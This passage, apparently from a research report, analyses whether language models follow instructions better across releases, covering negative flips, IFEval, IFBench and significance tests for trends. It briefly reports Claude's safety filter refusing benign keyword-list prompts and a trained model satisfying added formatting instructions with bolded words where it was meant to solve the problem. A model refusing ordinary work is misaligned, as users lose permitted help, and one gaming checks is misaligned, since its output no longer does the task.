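If three pass-or-fail results are not all the same, they split two to one, so two of the three pairs of runs disagree. Each disagreement counts as a negative flip or a gain depending on which run is treated as the older version, so on average half are negative flips. The expected rate of negative flips is therefore a third of the share of prompts with differing outcomes.

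Gemini 1.5 Pro would show negative flips on 4.7% of the prompts when compared with itself. On the full test that would be about 25 prompts, close to the 29 in the worked example, even though the model hadn't been updated. The standard error of its average score was still only 0.4 points. Chance gains and losses largely cancel in an average, so the average can be steady even when results on individual prompts vary.

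To get the baseline a comparison needs, the tester runs the old version twice and counts the negative flips between the runs, as in Kaplan's null test. The tester then counts the negative flips between the old version and the new one. Only the amount by which the second count exceeds the first is evidence of a change.

By this standard, most of the losses in the Claude pair look real, because chance alone would produce losses of only 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus, and the losses exceeded 5% in six categories. Chance explains almost none of the losses in the Llama pair. The baseline for GPT-4 Turbo is 3.1%, so chance could explain many of GPT-4o's smaller losses. But these baselines are averages over all kinds of instruction, and a sample of 150 prompts contains too few of each kind to show whether the variation is concentrated in one of them, such as length limits.

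A more thorough method is to estimate how often each version passes each item. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each and with some randomness. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points; the newer model did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, and the newer model did reliably better on 15.3% and reliably worse on 12.7%.

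The threshold for counting a question as "reliably" changed was low. In the Llama pair, it was a difference of two correct answers out of ten, and two versions that each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would differ by at least that much about half the time by luck. But in both pairs, more than 70% of the questions that counted as changed shifted by at least four answers out of ten.

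Cacioli also compared the Llama versions using a single run of each, without randomness. This flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. It missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had changed reliably, often because a model had become more or less likely to answer correctly without its most probable answer changing. Three attempts per question would have been enough for good reliability. These were knowledge questions, so the percentages may not apply to IFEval, but a single run has the same weakness there.

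Programmers normally rerun their old tests after every update and treat a new failure as a fault. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) use a case study on detecting toxic comments to argue that this practice needs fundamental changes for language models, whose answers vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt. A test suite that stops at the first new failure would often raise false alarms with a model as variable as Gemini 1.5 Pro.

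### Attempts to predict and prevent losses

Users would benefit from knowing in advance which prompts an update will break. Sheng and Lu tested whether these are the prompts on which the old version was least confident. They used five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 to v0.3, and Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. Average accuracy rose in all five.

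On a set of multiple-choice questions, the old model's confidence predicted fairly well which answers would flip from correct to wrong. In pairs of one flipped question and one that stayed correct, the old model was less confident about the flipped one 74 to 84% of the time, depending on the update. On a set of programming problems, the figure was only 44 to 64%, not much better than chance. Those estimates are rough, because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on the programming set. Still, following an instruction is more like writing a program than choosing an option, because a mistake anywhere in a long response can make it fail.

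Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of items with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost some gains. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of the three cases they highlight, by 1.8 points.

A developer can also try to prevent the losses during training, which is the purpose of MUSCLE. Echterhoff and colleagues start with the new model's adapter and train it further on the same task. They pull its predictions toward the new model's where it predicts the correct next token, and toward the old model's where it does not.

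For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method reduced the negative flip rate on HellaSwag from 10.27% to 6.10%, a cut of about 40%. It also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers that could be negative flips. The relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%. So the method preserves more of the old model's correct answers, but higher accuracy explains more than half of the 40% reduction.

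The method did little to reduce negative flips when an update greatly improved accuracy. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, it cut them by 1 to 5% on the multiple-choice tests. Between Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, they rose on HellaSwag from 3.09% to 3.33%. Echterhoff and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions, mathematics and summaries, but not general instruction following. The method also requires access to the weights of both models, so customers of OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't use it to protect their own prompts.

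### The same churn in newer models

More recent models still show this pattern on another task. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama to grade from 0 to 3 how relevant a text was to a search query. They kept the prompt fixed and counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's. The table shows results for the simpler of their two prompts, with accuracy for the 2019 data set and negative flips for the 2019 and 2020 sets combined.

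| Update | Accuracy, % | Negative flips, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8 → 35.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 58.1 → 42.8 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0 → 35.9 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8 → 54.1 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7 → 47.6 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0 → 46.7 | 2.3 |

Yu and colleagues' accuracy figures are incompatible with their description of the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades. Accuracy fell by 20 points on the 2019 data and by almost 22 on the 2020 data, and losses can't be smaller than the net fall, so GPT-5 Mini must have lost more than a third of its predecessor's correct grades. The 28.0% makes sense as a share of all grades, in which case GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of the correct ones. The Llama figures also fit this reading, since Llama 3.1 lost 6.7%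 and gained 21.8%, and the difference of 15.1 points lies between the increases in accuracy on the two data sets.

The rate of negative flips also depended on the prompt. The second prompt made the model grade each text against a fixed list of questions. Using this prompt lowered the rate from 28.0% to 11.5% of grades for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, but raised it from 4.8% to 11.5% for the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash.

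To check for chance, Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times on the 2019 data and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. But in the repeated IFEval runs, many individual results changed while the average stayed stable, so this check can't show how much of the 2.3% loss between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash is real. This limitation matters much less for the losses above 20%, which came with large falls in accuracy.

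Most of these losses were probably changes of judgment rather than failures to follow the prompt's format. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the errors behind the Gemini Flash losses. With the simpler prompt, it attributed 31.3% of the losses to the newer model giving too much weight to one aspect of the text and only 4.6% to a badly formatted answer. With the list of questions, it attributed 18.3% to the newer model reasoning soundly but then giving a final grade that contradicted its reasoning.

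## Tests with instructions the models had not seen

IFEval's prompts, its 25 types of instruction and the programs that check them have been public since November 2023. A later model's higher score could mean that it followed instructions better in general, or only that it had been trained on those 25 types. Newer tests use unfamiliar instructions, or familiar ones with the details changed, to help tell these explanations apart.

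### Scores near the ceiling

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) passed 95.9% of IFEval's 541 prompts under strict scoring, failing about 22. A model that also passed half of those 22 would score only two points higher. That is less than the 2.4-point difference between Llama 3.1 70B's scores in two testing setups, so IFEval can barely distinguish GPT-5 from a better model.

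Small models also do well on IFEval. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models score above 80%, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. GPT-4's four scores in 2023 ranged from 77% to 85%. A model that small is unlikely to match GPT-4 on every kind of instruction, so its score is probably high partly because the test is narrow.

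Errors in the test lower the ceiling further. Dong and colleagues corrected 49 of the prompts before using them. Most changes were clarifications. Some prompts, for example, asked for all capital letters without saying that the reply had to be in English, which the checking program assumed. But about a dozen prompts were impossible to follow or were scored in a way that penalized a model for following them. One required the letter "o" at least six times, while the program checked for fewer than six. Another told the model to repeat a request that contained commas and to use no commas. On the original test, a model that followed instructions perfectly would score about 98%, and a higher score would suggest that the model had learned the errors.

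### Fifty-eight new types of instruction

Alibaba and Google both trained their models on instructions that a program can check. Pyatkin and colleagues note that Nvidia also created such training data for its Nemotron-4 340B model, by combining synthetic prompts with instruction types from IFEval's list.

Pyatkin and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), created IFBench, a test with 58 new types of instruction, to see how models handle types they were not trained on. They collected some types from people who used language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only those that a short program could check. One type requires a response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. They added one or two such instructions to real requests from unreleased conversations in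 WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. People then checked that each instruction made sense with its request. The test has 300 prompts.

Scores were far lower than on IFEval. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, all released in 2025, scored below 50%. For three smaller models from late 2024, the paper gives exact scores on both tests, in percent:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
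|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 |

Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 built on Llama 3.1, led Qwen2.5 by almost eight points on IFEval but was slightly behind on IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to the types of instruction in IFEval, meaning that they learned to follow those types better than new ones. The lower scores alone don't prove this, because IFBench is also harder. Its creators chose challenging instructions, such as keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions, which would be difficult even for a model that had not been trained for any test.

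### What practice on IFEval's types teaches

The training experiments in the same paper are better evidence. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 types of instruction for training, none of which appear in either test. They trained models with reinforcement learning, using a program to check each response and reward the model for following the instructions. In one series of runs, they trained on these 29 types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the number of IFEval types made less difference to the IFBench score. Training on a test's own instruction types can therefore raise a model's score on that test without improving its performance on new types by as much.

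Another experiment varied the numbers within a single type of instruction. For example, a training prompt might set a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test prompts set one between 1 and 20. Models trained on a mismatched range like this scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range or a wider one.

IFEval can exaggerate how much better one model follows instructions than another. Pyatkin and colleagues trained two copies of the same version of Tülu 3 8B on the same prompts, one with reinforcement learning and the other on pairs of good and bad responses. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 10 points higher on IFEval (89.7% to 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% to 29.3%).

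Some of the skill does carry over to new types of instruction, though. After about a day of training on eight processors with a fuller set of instruction types, the same version of Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. It also rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although the training included none of IFBench's types. Its earlier low score had therefore reflected its training more than a fixed limit for a model of its size. *VerIF* (2025) also reports that training on five broad kinds of instruction raised scores in most IFEval categories, including some that the training had not covered, although the gains were larger in those it had.

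More training of this kind can also make the answers worse. In one example, Pyatkin and colleagues gave a trained model a math problem about a flower shop, along with instructions to include certain words and highlight several sections. The model repeated the required words in bold type instead of solving the problem. On AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, Tülu 3's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. Neither IFEval nor IFBench would show this loss, because both check only whether the model followed the added instructions.

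On this evidence, IFEval scores probably rose up to 2024 partly because models got better at following instructions in general and partly because they were trained on the types of instruction IFEval tests. How much each contributed is unknown for the main model families, because developers haven't published versions of their models trained without those types.

### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores on IFBench have risen quickly too. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, added the test to its overall index in 2025. Ai2 (2026) published the company's results in May 2026: 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 75.9% for GPT-5.5, and between 54.3% and 58.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. By November, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

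Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index but more than 15 points behind GPT-5.5 on IFBench. The company's Declan Jackson told Ai2 that following complex instructions overlaps little with the abilities most developers focus on, such as coding, and rarely improves as a by-product of work on them. This fits the evidence that post-training can improve instruction following without changing what a model knows.

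IFBench becomes more open to the same doubt as IFEval the longer it is in use, because its 58 instruction types and the 29 training types are now public. Most of the leading models also reason at length before they answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model that Artificial Analysis still lists, used only 68,000 tokens for the whole test, the third-lowest total. Comparing it with the leaders would not separate the effect of better training from the effect of more computation per answer.

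### Ten versions of every prompt

IFEval++ keeps the same 25 types of instruction but changes the prompts. Dong and colleagues used a language model to write nine "cousins" of each original prompt. One original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Three of its cousins reword the request. Three add a harmless extra instruction, such as to separate paragraphs with a blank line, which the program doesn't check. The last three change the requirement itself, for example to "around 450 words". If the requirement has nothing to adjust, as with JSON output, they change the task instead.

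The score, reliable@k, is 1 for a group of k related prompts if the model passes all of them and 0 otherwise. The published figure is the average over the 541 groups. With k = 1, this average equals ordinary accuracy. The main results use k = 10, which covers the original prompt and nine related ones.

GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on IFEval to 78.4% on this measure, and the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, had the largest relative drop, 61.8%, from 58.0% to 22.2%.

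A large part of these drops is arithmetic, as it is for prompts with many instructions. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain groups. Dong and colleagues also gave four models each original prompt ten times, with some randomness, and counted how often all ten responses passed. These are the results for three of them, in percent:

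| Model | IFEval, one attempt | Same prompt, all ten attempts | All ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Repeating the prompt lowered the scores, but changing it lowered them considerably more.

Rewording the prompts lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score less than changing what they asked for. The model passed the original and all three rewordings in 88.9% of groups, about three points below its ordinary score. With an extra instruction or a changed requirement, the figure was about 80%. If the model had simply memorized IFEval's prompts, rewording them should have lowered its score more. Its high score therefore doesn't seem to depend on having seen the exact prompts, although it may still depend on practice with the 25 instruction types.

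Models followed some requirements much less consistently than others across versions of a prompt. Six leading models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, produced valid JSON on an average of 92.5% of individual prompts, but on all ten versions of a prompt in only 56.8% of groups. For adding a title in double angle brackets, the figures were 99.1% and 96.0%.

Newer models generally did better on IFEval++. Llama 3.1 70B scored 57.1% on all ten versions and Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.0%. Meta reported a gain of 4.6 points on IFEval between the same two models. Neither model could have trained on the cousin prompts, because Dong and colleagues wrote them after both releases. Qwen3 8B scored 24 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B, but Qwen3 reasoned before answering and Qwen2.5 did not.

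### Hundreds of keywords in one prompt

IFEval prompts contain at most three instructions. In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues introduced IFScale, which puts up to 500 into one prompt. The model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, such as "customer" and "revenue". A program looks for exact matches, so "customers" doesn't count. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models with lists of 10 to 500 words. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in that test performed steadily up to a certain number of instructions, then declined more sharply.

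The most prominent rerun is *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) by Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications and ends the piece by recommending its product. Arize first retested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were within 3 points of the original ones for short lists but about 10 points apart for lists of 500 words, where the older models missed up to half of the words.

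The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize made the lists longer. By its figures, GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at that length. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000 words, but on longer lists it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

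The gain is too large for the choice of setup to explain, but Arize overstates the result in its title. Every instruction on the list is to include a word, so the test measures how long a list a model can work through. Arize calls this a proxy for other kinds of instruction. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses about 50, so it would fail the prompt under IFEval's stricter way of counting. Arize also had to remove dangerous-sounding words and retry many prompts because Claude's safety filter refused them. If Arize's accuracy figures leave out those refusals, they make Claude look more reliable than a user would have found it.

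### Newer releases that did worse

Declines between releases continued after 2024. *GhostShell* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models control a small four-legged robot by writing tagged commands. Each model attempted each of the 30 tasks five times, and a program scored the commands from 0 to 1 by comparing them with a reference solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.77, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.83 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.73. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same, at 0.73, 0.74 and 0.74.

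Three tasks account for about two-thirds of the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. In one, the robot had to keep nodding until it had taken three steps backward, which requires putting one command inside another. Sonnet 4 averaged 0.80 on this task and Sonnet 4.5 scored zero. Gong and colleagues suggest that training for conversation or safety may weaken this kind of precise output, but they did not test the idea. Workable commands also lose points if they differ from the reference, so part of the decline may be a change of style.

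Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, had models referee a role-playing game. The prompt told the model to require a dice roll if and only if a player's action involved meaningful risk or difficulty. Players described their actions either plainly or in ways meant to talk the referee out of a roll. The table shows how often three GPT models made the wrong decision, in percent:

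| Player's wording | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.9 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| Claims expertise | 13.3 | 19.0 | 5.2 |
| Gives a spurious reason | 27.5 | 43.1 | 19.5 |
| Plays down the risk | 16.2 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| All | 14.3 | 18.2 | 7.2 |

GPT-5.4 was slightly better than GPT-5 at applying the rule to plain descriptions but much easier to mislead with a spurious reason. GPT-5.5 did better than both with every wording. Other families also got worse with some releases. Claude Sonnet's failure rate rose from 3.4% with version 4.5 to 4.8% with 4.6, then fell to 3.1% with Sonnet 5. Gemini Flash's fell from 7.7% with version 2.5 to 4.7% with 3, then rose to 6.5% with 3.5.

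With 5,376 cases per model, a four-point change is unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller changes are less certain because many cases reword the same situation. The task also requires judging what counts as risky, so it measures more than obedience to an explicit rule.

In the two referee results for spring 2026, the models also rank in the opposite order from IFBench. GPT-5.4 scored 73.9% on IFBench, at least 15 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but made nearly four times as many mistakes as Sonnet when acting as referee. The two tests used different reasoning settings, which may explain some of the reversal. Still, a model can evidently be good at following unusual formatting rules without being good at keeping to a rule when a user argues against it.

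### Models that testers can no longer run

The ideal way to find out whether instruction following improved in general between 2022 and 2024 would be to run early and late models from each family on a new test such as IFBench. This is no longer possible for many commercial models. OpenAI, for example, shut down the text-davinci models a year and a half before IFBench appeared. The oldest OpenAI model in the IFEval++ study is the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the third of that model's four snapshots.

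Arize wrote that three models from 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be retired in June 2026, a month after it tested them. After that, nobody outside the companies could check its comparison of old and new models.

Losing access to a model also affects tests that use it as a grader. To measure whether their training had made answers worse, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate responses with the added instructions left out. If GPT-4.1 were unavailable, a tester would have to use another grader and couldn't tell whether a different rating came from the answers or the grader. IFEval and IFBench avoid this problem because ordinary programs check the answers.

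Testers could still run IFBench on the downloadable models, for example on Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.3 at 70 billion parameters.

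## What two to five releases per family can show

Suppose a tester ran all four of those Llama models on IFBench and each scored higher than the one before. The scores could still mislead, because the prompts are only a sample of what people ask for, and any model's score could be a few points too high or too low. With only four releases, the rising order could also be luck. Using more prompts would make each score more precise, but the trend would still rest on four releases.

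### The margin of error on IFEval

IFEval's 541 prompts are a sample of the many similar prompts its creators could have written. If a model passes a share p of n prompts, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such prompts. For a model that passes 80% of IFEval's prompts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/541), or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, above and below the measured score.

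When a tester compares two models, both scores have an error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 2.4 points, and the 95% interval is ±4.8 points. Every gain Meta reported between consecutive Llama releases is smaller than that.

Even these margins are too narrow if prompts of the same type tend to succeed or fail together, as they do when a model keeps making the same mistake. IFEval has about 22 prompts for each of its 25 types of instruction. A correlation of only 0.05 between results on prompts of the same type would double the variance and raise the margin of error for a single score from 3.4 to 4.8 points.

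*[IFEVAL Dataset] Inquiry on Performance Metrics Decrease in LLaMA 3.1 Strict Levels*, a user's post on the Llama 3.1 8B discussion board, reports a decline between versions dated July 18 and July 22, 2024. The strict prompt-level score fell from 76.2% (412 prompts) to 73.4% (397 prompts). This 2.8-point drop has a standard error of 2.6, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 29% of the time. The loose score fell further, from 81.3% to 77.3%, but that is still only 1.7 standard errors. The post's table labels this change an increase. The four scores averaged 81.5 for the first version and 79.0 for the second, and Meta's published figure of 80.4 lies between them.

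The user asked Meta whether the change was intentional. The post also lists 118 affected instructions but doesn't explain exactly what was counted. They cover all 25 instruction types, which looks more like scattered changes than a single systematic fault.

### What a paired test adds

Both versions answered the same prompts, but the calculation above treats them as if they had answered different ones. A paired test uses only the prompts on which the versions differ and checks whether those prompts split evenly between gains and losses.

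The same net loss of 15 prompts is stronger evidence of a decline when fewer prompts changed outcome. If the July 22 version lost 20 prompts and gained 5, a split that uneven would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time. If it lost 60 and gained 45, the figure would be 17%. The decline would be significant at the 5% level only if about 50 or fewer prompts changed outcome. The post doesn't include results for individual prompts, so readers can't run the test.

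*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) gives the necessary counts for a set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 both solved 71 of them, Opus alone solved another 62, and Sonnet alone another 37. Only the last two counts distinguish the models, and if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. But half of the 62 tasks came from one software project, SymPy, so they are not fully independent. Opus also belongs to a higher tier than Sonnet, and these counts can't show whether its lead comes from its tier or its later release date.

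Even a statistically significant difference may not last. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models 30 mechanics problems made impossible by changing one value or assumption. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of them and its predecessor Opus 4.8 rejected 7, a gap far too large to be explained by sampling error. When Yang and Wang repeated the test, the counts were 12 and 9. Another gap between an older and a newer version did persist.

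The service itself can change between test dates. Vasilyev found that Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral judgments of presidential actions on five of the seven days from September 15 to 21, 2026. The share of actions it scored as having no material effect rose from at most 2.5% to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other. Its judgments returned to normal on September 22. Anthropic's published system prompt for the model had not changed, and the cause is unknown. Nothing connects this episode to Yang and Wang's result, but a tester who ran Opus 5 only on those days would have gotten unusual results, however many prompts they used.

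### Three, four or five releases in a row

Comparing two releases involves only those two models, but when judging whether a family tends to improve, the sample size is the number of releases in that family.

If release order had nothing to do with scores, every order of the scores would be equally likely. Only one of the n! possible orders of n scores rises at every step, so the probability of a perfect rise is 1/n!. The other common method is to fit a straight line. The last column shows how strong the correlation must be for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, which counts a fall as well as a rise.

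| Releases | Possible orders | Probability of a perfect rise | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.878 |

Three releases cannot give convincing evidence of a trend by their order alone. Four can, but only if scores rise at every step and the tester decided beforehand to look for a rise. If the tester would have found a steady decline just as interesting, the probability of getting such a result by chance doubles from 0.042 to 0.083.

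Alibaba's scores for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen models were 55.8, 77.6 and 84.1. Their correlation with release order is 0.955, well short of 0.997. Still, a gain of 28 points on 541 prompts can't be sampling error, and Qwen2.5 certainly passed more of these prompts than Qwen1.5. But the three scores can't establish a tendency that would justify expecting the next Qwen to do better again.

With so few releases, the result can depend on whether scores are plotted against release order or release date. Meta's scores for Llama at 70 billion parameters rose by exactly 4.6 points twice. Their correlation with release order (1, 2, 3) is 1.000, which passes the test, but their correlation with release month is 0.990, which fails.

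With five releases, two neighbors can be in the wrong order and the series can still show a trend that chance would rarely produce. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) tested how well five successive Claude Opus models and five GPT models could improve the program through which another model works. They held the tasks, the budget and the software fixed within each series and ran every release three times. Rank correlations between release order and improvement ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. A correlation of 0.90 means that one pair of neighbors is out of order. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 have a correlation at least that high, so chance alone would produce one 4.2% of the time.

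### Pooling the families in RuLES

Several short series together can show more than any one of them. The RuLES test of rule-following, for example, covers four releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of GPT-4 Turbo, two of Mistral 7B and three of Claude, if we count Claude 3 Opus as the successor to Claude 2.1. These series contain 6, 1, 1 and 3 pairs of releases, or 11 in all. A pair is in the wrong order if the older model scored higher.

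Two pairs are: the last two GPT-3.5 snapshots and the two Mistral models. To find out how often chance would do as well, one counts the possible orders of each series by their number of wrong pairs:

| Series | No wrong pairs | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All together | 1 | 7 | 24 |

The 7 in the bottom row is the sum of the column above it, because a single wrong pair can be in any of the four series. The 24 consists of 7 orders with both wrong pairs in the same series and 17 with one in each of two series. Including the one order with no wrong pairs, 32 orders have at most two wrong pairs, out of 24 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 576. The one-sided p-value, the probability of getting an order at least this good by chance, is 32/576 = 0.056.

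With Claude 3 Sonnet as the third Claude model, the number of wrong pairs rises to four, because Sonnet scored below both Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Of the 576 orders, 175 do at least that well, so p = 0.30. RuLES therefore offers either moderate evidence of improvement or almost none, depending on the debatable choice of a successor to Claude 2.1.

The count ignores the size of a difference, so GPT-4 Turbo's tiny gain gets the same weight as Mistral's large loss. If GPT-4 Turbo's gain alone had been a loss, as it was when the rules were in the system message, there would be three wrong pairs with Opus and p would be 0.15.

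The calculation also assumes that the families are independent, so a rise in one doesn't make a rise in another more likely. This is doubtful for OpenAI's two families. The two GPT-4 Turbo previews have the same dates as the last two GPT-3.5 snapshots (1106 and 0125), and OpenAI may well have used some of the same new training data for both. Without GPT-4 Turbo, p is 25/288, or 0.087. Companies also copy each other's methods, which could make all the families rise together.

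The developers' own IFEval scores look like stronger evidence of improvement. Two Llama tiers and one Qwen tier, with two, three and three releases, rose at every step. If the order were random, the probability of that would be 1/72, or 0.014. Both Llama tiers came from the same generations, so counting only the larger one alongside the Qwen tier raises the probability to 1/36, or 0.028. But if companies hold back models that don't beat their predecessors, published scores can keep rising even when training methods aren't getting better.

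### Newer models that are also larger or from another company

A rise in scores with release date doesn't show that the date was the cause. If a family's newest model is also its largest, size may explain the rise. If the most recent models in a study come mainly from the strongest developer, scores will rise with date even if no developer improved. A cheaper new model can instead make a family seem to have got worse.

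Model size alone can have a large effect. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) compared the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss on 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline. The models disagreed on 15. OpenAI released both on the same day, so none of this difference reflects progress over time.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows how to account for differences between developers and what can happen when the analysis also separates tiers. The study asked models to name one item from a category, such as trees, and measured how unusual their answers were compared with those of other models, not how well they followed instructions. Parikh tested whether answers became more conventional with each release across 58 models in six families. The analysis compared each model only with others from its own family, then shuffled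 the release order within families 20,000 times to estimate what chance would produce.

The correlation between release order and unusualness was −0.27 (p = 0.042), but some series mixed tiers. The Gemini series, for example, ran from 2.5 Pro to the lighter 3.6 Flash. When Parikh separated small models from large ones, the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42). Leaving out Claude strengthened it to −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh made that exclusion after seeing the data and doesn't treat the result as confirmation. A study with 58 models could barely separate release date from tier, and no single test covers more than a fraction of the 59 releases on record for 2022 to 2024.

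In *SkillForgeBench*, which tests whether agents meet detailed requirements in long tasks, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted lines relating scores to release dates for eight models from six developers. All the correlations were above 0.68, and scores for following the required procedure rose by 2.2 points a month. With eight models, however, a correlation must reach 0.707 to be significant at the 5% level, so the weakest of these may fall short. The three Claude models in the study, from oldest to newest, are Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Each newer model is also in a higher tier, so the effects of date and tier can't be separated.

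Many prompts per model can make such a trend look more certain than it is. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, ran eight models from three developers on 12 versions of each of three business tasks. If the 96 scores for a task were treated as independent, a correlation of 0.20 would be significant, but with eight models the correlation must be more than three times as large. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by clustering the errors by model, which accounts for the similarity among one model's scores. They found gains of 18 to 50 percentage points a year, with p below 0.01 on all three tasks. But with only eight clusters, the usual formula for clustered errors tends to make results look too certain. The gains were large enough that the newest models probably were better at these tasks, but the sample mixes developers and tiers, so it can't support a conclusion about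 any one family.

Sometimes the test setup changes along with the model. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, a 2026 study of how coding agents follow written instructions, ran Claude Opus 4.7 with a newer version of the coding tool than Opus 4.6, because the older version didn't support the newer model's way of adjusting how long it reasons. A test of whether one effect differed between models gave p = 0.0002 with Opus 4.7 included, and p = 0.33 among only the models that ran on the same tool version. The study therefore draws no conclusion about the model alone.

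### Choices made after seeing the scores

Someone who searches the record for declines is likely to find some even if no model got worse. If nothing changed at any of the 36 steps within tiers and a tester compared each pair of releases on one benchmark at the 5% level, there would be a 60% chance of at least one significant decline. Testing IFEval's nine categories separately would take 324 comparisons and produce about eight false declines on average.

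The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 36 comparisons, a model scoring around 80% on IFEval would have to drop almost eight points for the decline to count, treating the models as independent. A similar rough calculation for RuLES puts Mistral's decline at about seven standard errors, which easily passes, and the decline of GPT-3.5 Turbo's last snapshot at a little under two, which doesn't. The GPT-3.5 Turbo decline may still be real, but one of about that size would be expected by chance among enough updates.

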